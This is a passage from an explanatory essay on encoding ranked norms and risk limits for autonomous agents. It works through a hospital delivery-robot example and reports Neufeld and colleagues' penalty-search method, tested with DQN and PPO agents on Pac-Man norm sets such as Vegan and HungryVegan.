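A slack of 0.001 therefore gets the medicine delivered by the quiet route. The engineer doesn't need to choose the slack precisely, because any value in a hundredfold range gives the same result.

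Slack lets a planner choose a route even when every option is dangerous. If a fire makes every route at least 5% likely to injure someone, no route meets a fixed limit of 0.1%. Slack instead limits how much riskier a route can be than the safest one available, so the safest route is still allowed.

The drawback of this flexibility is that an option the robot would never choose can affect its decision. Suppose the slack is 0.00995. While waiting is possible, the lowest risk is 0, so the crowded route's risk of 0.01 is just above the ceiling of 0.00995 and the robot takes the quiet route. If waiting becomes impossible, the lowest risk is 0.0001 and the ceiling rises to 0.01005. The crowded route is now allowed, and the robot takes it to spare the ward. This violates contraction consistency, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists as a standard condition of rational choice and which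 requires that removing other options should not make a permissible choice impermissible.

The planner also gives no value to safety within the slack. With a slack of 0.01, the robot accepts a hundred times the collision risk to avoid six steps in the ward, and it would accept the same increase to avoid one step.

Setting the slack for a whole run is difficult if the planner removes actions state by state. Because small losses accumulate over a run, the planner can allow a loss of only $(1-\gamma)\delta$ per step to guarantee a total loss of at most $\delta$. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a total slack of 0.001, the margin per step is 0.00001. Setting off by the quiet route loses about 0.0001 in a single decision, so the planner rejects it and the robot still waits, using none of the total slack.

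### Ten trips and an eleventh

A robot makes many deliveries, so the engineer has to decide what the 0.001 covers. If it covers all trips together, ten trips by the quiet route have a combined collision probability of

$$1-(1-0.0001)^{10}=0.00099955$$

which is just under the limit. An eleventh trip would raise it to about 0.0011. The robot therefore serves ten patients and then stops, although the eleventh delivery is as safe as the first and may be more urgent. A planner that knows all the orders in advance could pick the ten most important, but it would still leave the others undelivered.

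If the limit covers each trip separately, the robot never has to stop, and the risk accumulates:

| Trips by the quiet route | Probability of at least one collision | Expected number of collisions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.1% | 0.001 |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 0.1 |
| 6,931 | 50% | 0.69 |
| 50,000 | 99.3% | 5 |

At 20 deliveries a day, the probability that the robot has hit someone reaches 50% within a year, and the expected number of collisions grows without limit. Renewing the allowance every day or every shift is a compromise between the two rules, but the length of the period is another arbitrary number. The engineer must also decide whether ten robots in one hospital share an allowance or have one each, which is the same question Huemer raises about juries.

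A finite weight avoids this choice. With a collision weight of 10,000, the quiet route has an expected penalty of 7 on both the first trip and the eleventh, compared with 10 for waiting. Expected penalties add up, so if each trip is worth making, all of them together are too. An engineer can still object to the total number of injuries, but the remedy is a higher weight or a safer robot.

### A score for learning agents

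The repair Neufeld and colleagues propose in 2026 also amounts to finite weights, although it starts from a ranking. Their earlier method, the ordered restraining bolt, needs too much memory for large environments, so they now search for penalties by trial and error and score the resulting behaviour.

For a run with total reward $G$ and $v_i$ violations of norm $i$, the score of a policy is

$$\zeta=\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{G}{r_{\max}}\Big]+\sum_{i=1}^{N}b^{\,w(i)}\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{m_i-v_i}{m_i}\Big]$$

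Here $r_{\max}$ is the highest possible reward and $m_i$ is the largest number of times a run can violate norm $i$. Each fraction in the sum is therefore 1 if the run never violates the norm and 0 if it violates the norm $m_i$ times. The rank $w(i)$ is higher for more important norms, and two norms may share a rank. The base $b \ge 1$ sets how much more each rank counts than the one below.

Sherali and Soyster's result on ranked objectives implies that a large enough base reproduces the strict order. Neufeld and colleagues choose a small base, $b=10$, so that a big improvement on a lower-ranked norm can make up for a slight loss on a higher-ranked one.

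Suppose the hospital robot's norms have ranks 3 for collisions, 2 for delivery and 1 for the ward, and a run can contain at most one collision, one late delivery and six steps in the ward. Leaving out the ordinary reward, the options lose these amounts from the highest possible score:

| Base | Quiet route | Crowded route | Waiting | Choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 5.01 | 1.25 | 25 | Crowded route |
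| 10 | 10.1 | 10 | 100 | Crowded route |
| 20 | 20.8 | 80 | 400 | Quiet route |
| 10,000 | 100,010,000 | 10,000,000,000 | 100,000,000 | Waiting |

The robot leaves its dock at any moderate base, so the score prevents the paralysis. But with $b=10$, it takes the crowded route, because a collision counts as 600 times as bad as a step in the ward and the quiet route becomes the better choice only at 606 times.

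### Searching for the penalties

The agent learns from its ordinary reward and the penalties of a normative restraining bolt, not from this score. A search program proposes a penalty for each norm, scores the behaviour of agents trained with those penalties, and uses the results so far to propose new penalties. For each set of norms, Neufeld and colleagues ran 100 such trials with penalties between 50 and 5,000. Each trial trained five policies and tested each on 1,000 games.

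Training one policy for 20 million steps took about five hours on one processor core, so a full search at that length takes about 2,500 core-hours. The search does not need transition probabilities, unlike the method with ordered bolts. Neufeld and colleagues checked the new search by repeating the merchant experiment, and found different penalties but the same policy.

In theory, this particular score makes the search unnecessary. It is a weighted sum of the reward and the violations, so an agent that learns perfectly and doesn't discount would maximise it with a penalty of

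$$r_i=\frac{b^{\,w(i)}\,r_{\max}}{m_i}$$

for each violation. Real agents discount and learn imperfectly, and very large penalties can make neural networks hard to train. Searching finds penalties that work for the learner at hand, and it would also work for scores that are not weighted sums.

The learners are two standard deep reinforcement learning algorithms. A deep Q-network (DQN) estimates the value of each action. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusts the policy directly and limits how much each update can change it. Both use neural networks that receive 83 features of the game, such as the positions of the ghosts, plus the current state of each norm's automaton.

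### Six sets of norms in Pac-Man

The maze has 55 food pellets, one blue and one orange ghost, and two of the special pellets that make ghosts edible. As in the earlier Pac-Man tests, eating ghosts earns points, so an agent without norms eats nearly all it can. The highest possible score is 1,795. Neufeld and colleagues tested six sets of norms:

| Norm set | What it requires |
| --- | --- |
| Vegan | Eat no ghosts |
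| Vegetarian | Eat no ghosts except blue ones |
| Hungry | Eat a ghost before the score reaches 100 |
| HungryVegan | Hungry and Vegan together |
| HungryVegetarian | Hungry and Vegetarian together |
| HungryPenaltyVegan | HungryVegan, and stop for one turn after eating a ghost |

In HungryVegan, the norms conflict whenever Pac-Man reaches 100 points, and the duty to eat a ghost ranks higher. The best Pac-Man can do in a full game is eat one ghost early and no others. In HungryVegetarian, Pac-Man can satisfy both norms by eating a blue ghost early. The duty to stop is a contrary-to-duty obligation.

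With the penalties chosen, Neufeld and colleagues trained 20 new policies for each entry below and tested each policy on 10,000 games:

| Norm set | Learner | Games that broke the Hungry norm | Forbidden ghosts eaten per game | Games won | Average score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No norms | DQN | 64.7% | 3.71 | 84.2% | 1,490 |
| No norms | PPO | 72.7% | 3.64 | 85.2% | 1,498 |
| Vegan | DQN | – | 0.009 | 93.1% | 869 |
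| Vegan | PPO | – | 0.005 | 89.2% | 839 |
| Vegetarian | DQN | – | 0.053 | 89.9% | 1,214 |
| Vegetarian | PPO | – | 0.024 | 87.7% | 963 |
| Hungry | DQN | 12.1% | – | 82.4% | 1,438 |
| Hungry | PPO | 5.6% | – | 83.2% | 1,441 |
| HungryVegan | DQN | 40.6% | 0.093 | 18.1% | 44 |
| HungryVegan | PPO | 3.6% | 1.03 | 81.7% | 909 |
| HungryPenaltyVegan | DQN | 11.9% | 0.860 | 77.4% | 856 |
| HungryPenaltyVegan | PPO | 3.3% | 1.10 | 90.0% | 1,030 |

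(The first two rows count every ghost as forbidden.)

The agents learned the simple ban well and still won about nine games in ten, so they did not stand still to stay safe. The permission to eat blue ghosts was harder to learn. PPO ate 0.73 of them per game, against 1.90 for DQN, and scored about 250 points less. Neufeld and colleagues think PPO had trouble telling the ghosts apart.

PPO also resolved the conflict almost ideally. It broke the higher norm in about 4% of games and otherwise usually ate exactly one ghost, eating more than one in only 5.6% of games. DQN broke the higher norm in about 41% of games, and this figure understates how poorly it did. It ate a forbidden ghost in at most 9% of games, so in about half of all games it neither ate a ghost nor broke the duty to eat one. This is possible only if the score never reached 100, so in those games the agent satisfied the duty vacuously,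 by losing or stalling before the deadline.

These results are weak evidence that DQN can't handle conflicts. Neufeld and colleagues used PPO to search for the HungryVegan penalties, then gave the same penalties to DQN. When they added the duty to stop, with newly chosen penalties, DQN's failures on the higher norm fell from 41% to 12%. An extra norm doesn't make the conflict easier, so the penalties or the training probably caused the higher failure rate. DQN never broke the duty to stop, and PPO broke it about three times in 1,000 games.

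The researchers also trained DQN on images of the game instead of the prepared features. It learned the Vegan norm very well, eating about one forbidden ghost in 1,000 games, and the Vegetarian and Hungry norms less reliably. It learned no good policies from images for the three combined norm sets. The penalty for missing the early ghost comes long after the mistake, and the ban on eating ghosts discourages the agent from discovering how to avoid that penalty.

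### Raising the base

To see how much the base $b$ matters, Neufeld and colleagues took the penalties they had already tried for HungryVegetarian and worked out which they would have chosen at other values of $b$. As $b$ grows, the agent with the chosen penalties breaks the higher-priority norm, to eat a ghost early, only slightly less often, but it breaks the ban on eating orange ghosts much more often. The game score rises because those ghosts are worth points. The chosen penalties change in jumps, at $b$ values of about 6.9, 11.5 and 61, because the search had tried only 100 combinations.

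This supports the case against a strict order, since a very large base produces a small gain on one norm and a large loss on another. It is less clear how much of the pattern comes from the norms and how much from the search. A perfect player would face little trade-off between the two norms here, because eating a blue ghost early satisfies both.

The search can also miss better penalties. For HungryVegetarian, one set of penalties led DQN to break the higher norm in 17% of games and eat 0.21 orange ghosts per game. Another set reduced these to 8% and 0.05 but lowered the game score by about 40 points. With $b=10$, the second set clearly has the higher $\zeta$.

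### Rare collisions and the choice of a base

In Pac-Man, one method can teach a neural network bans, exceptions, deadlines and contrary-to-duty obligations, and the agent keeps playing although some risk of a violation remains. But the agent gets exact facts from the simulator, such as whether it has just eaten an orange ghost. A car or a hospital robot would have to recognise such facts with its own sensors, and Neufeld and colleagues warn that mistakes would lead to missing or undeserved penalties.

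Violations in the game are also frequent enough to count in a search trial of 5,000 games. The quiet route leads to only one collision in 10,000 trips, so about 61% of trials of that size would contain no collisions. The program would then score the route as perfectly safe, missing the kind of small risk that kept the car in the garage. A test of 200,000 trips, the size of the final evaluation, would include about 20 collisions, but the search would already have chosen the penalties.

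The designer must also choose $b$, and the ranking gives little guidance. Even with $b$ fixed, the trade-offs depend on details that seem unrelated to importance. For example, if the quiet ward is large enough that a run can include 60 steps there instead of six, each step counts a tenth as much, and at $b=10$ the hospital robot switches from the crowded route to the quiet one.

Adding a norm can have the same effect, even if every option complies with it. Suppose the hospital adds a rule about switching off corridor lights and ranks it between delivery and the ward. Collisions and delivery each move up a rank, so a collision now counts 6,000 times as much as a step in the ward, up from 600, and the robot leaves the crowded corridor.
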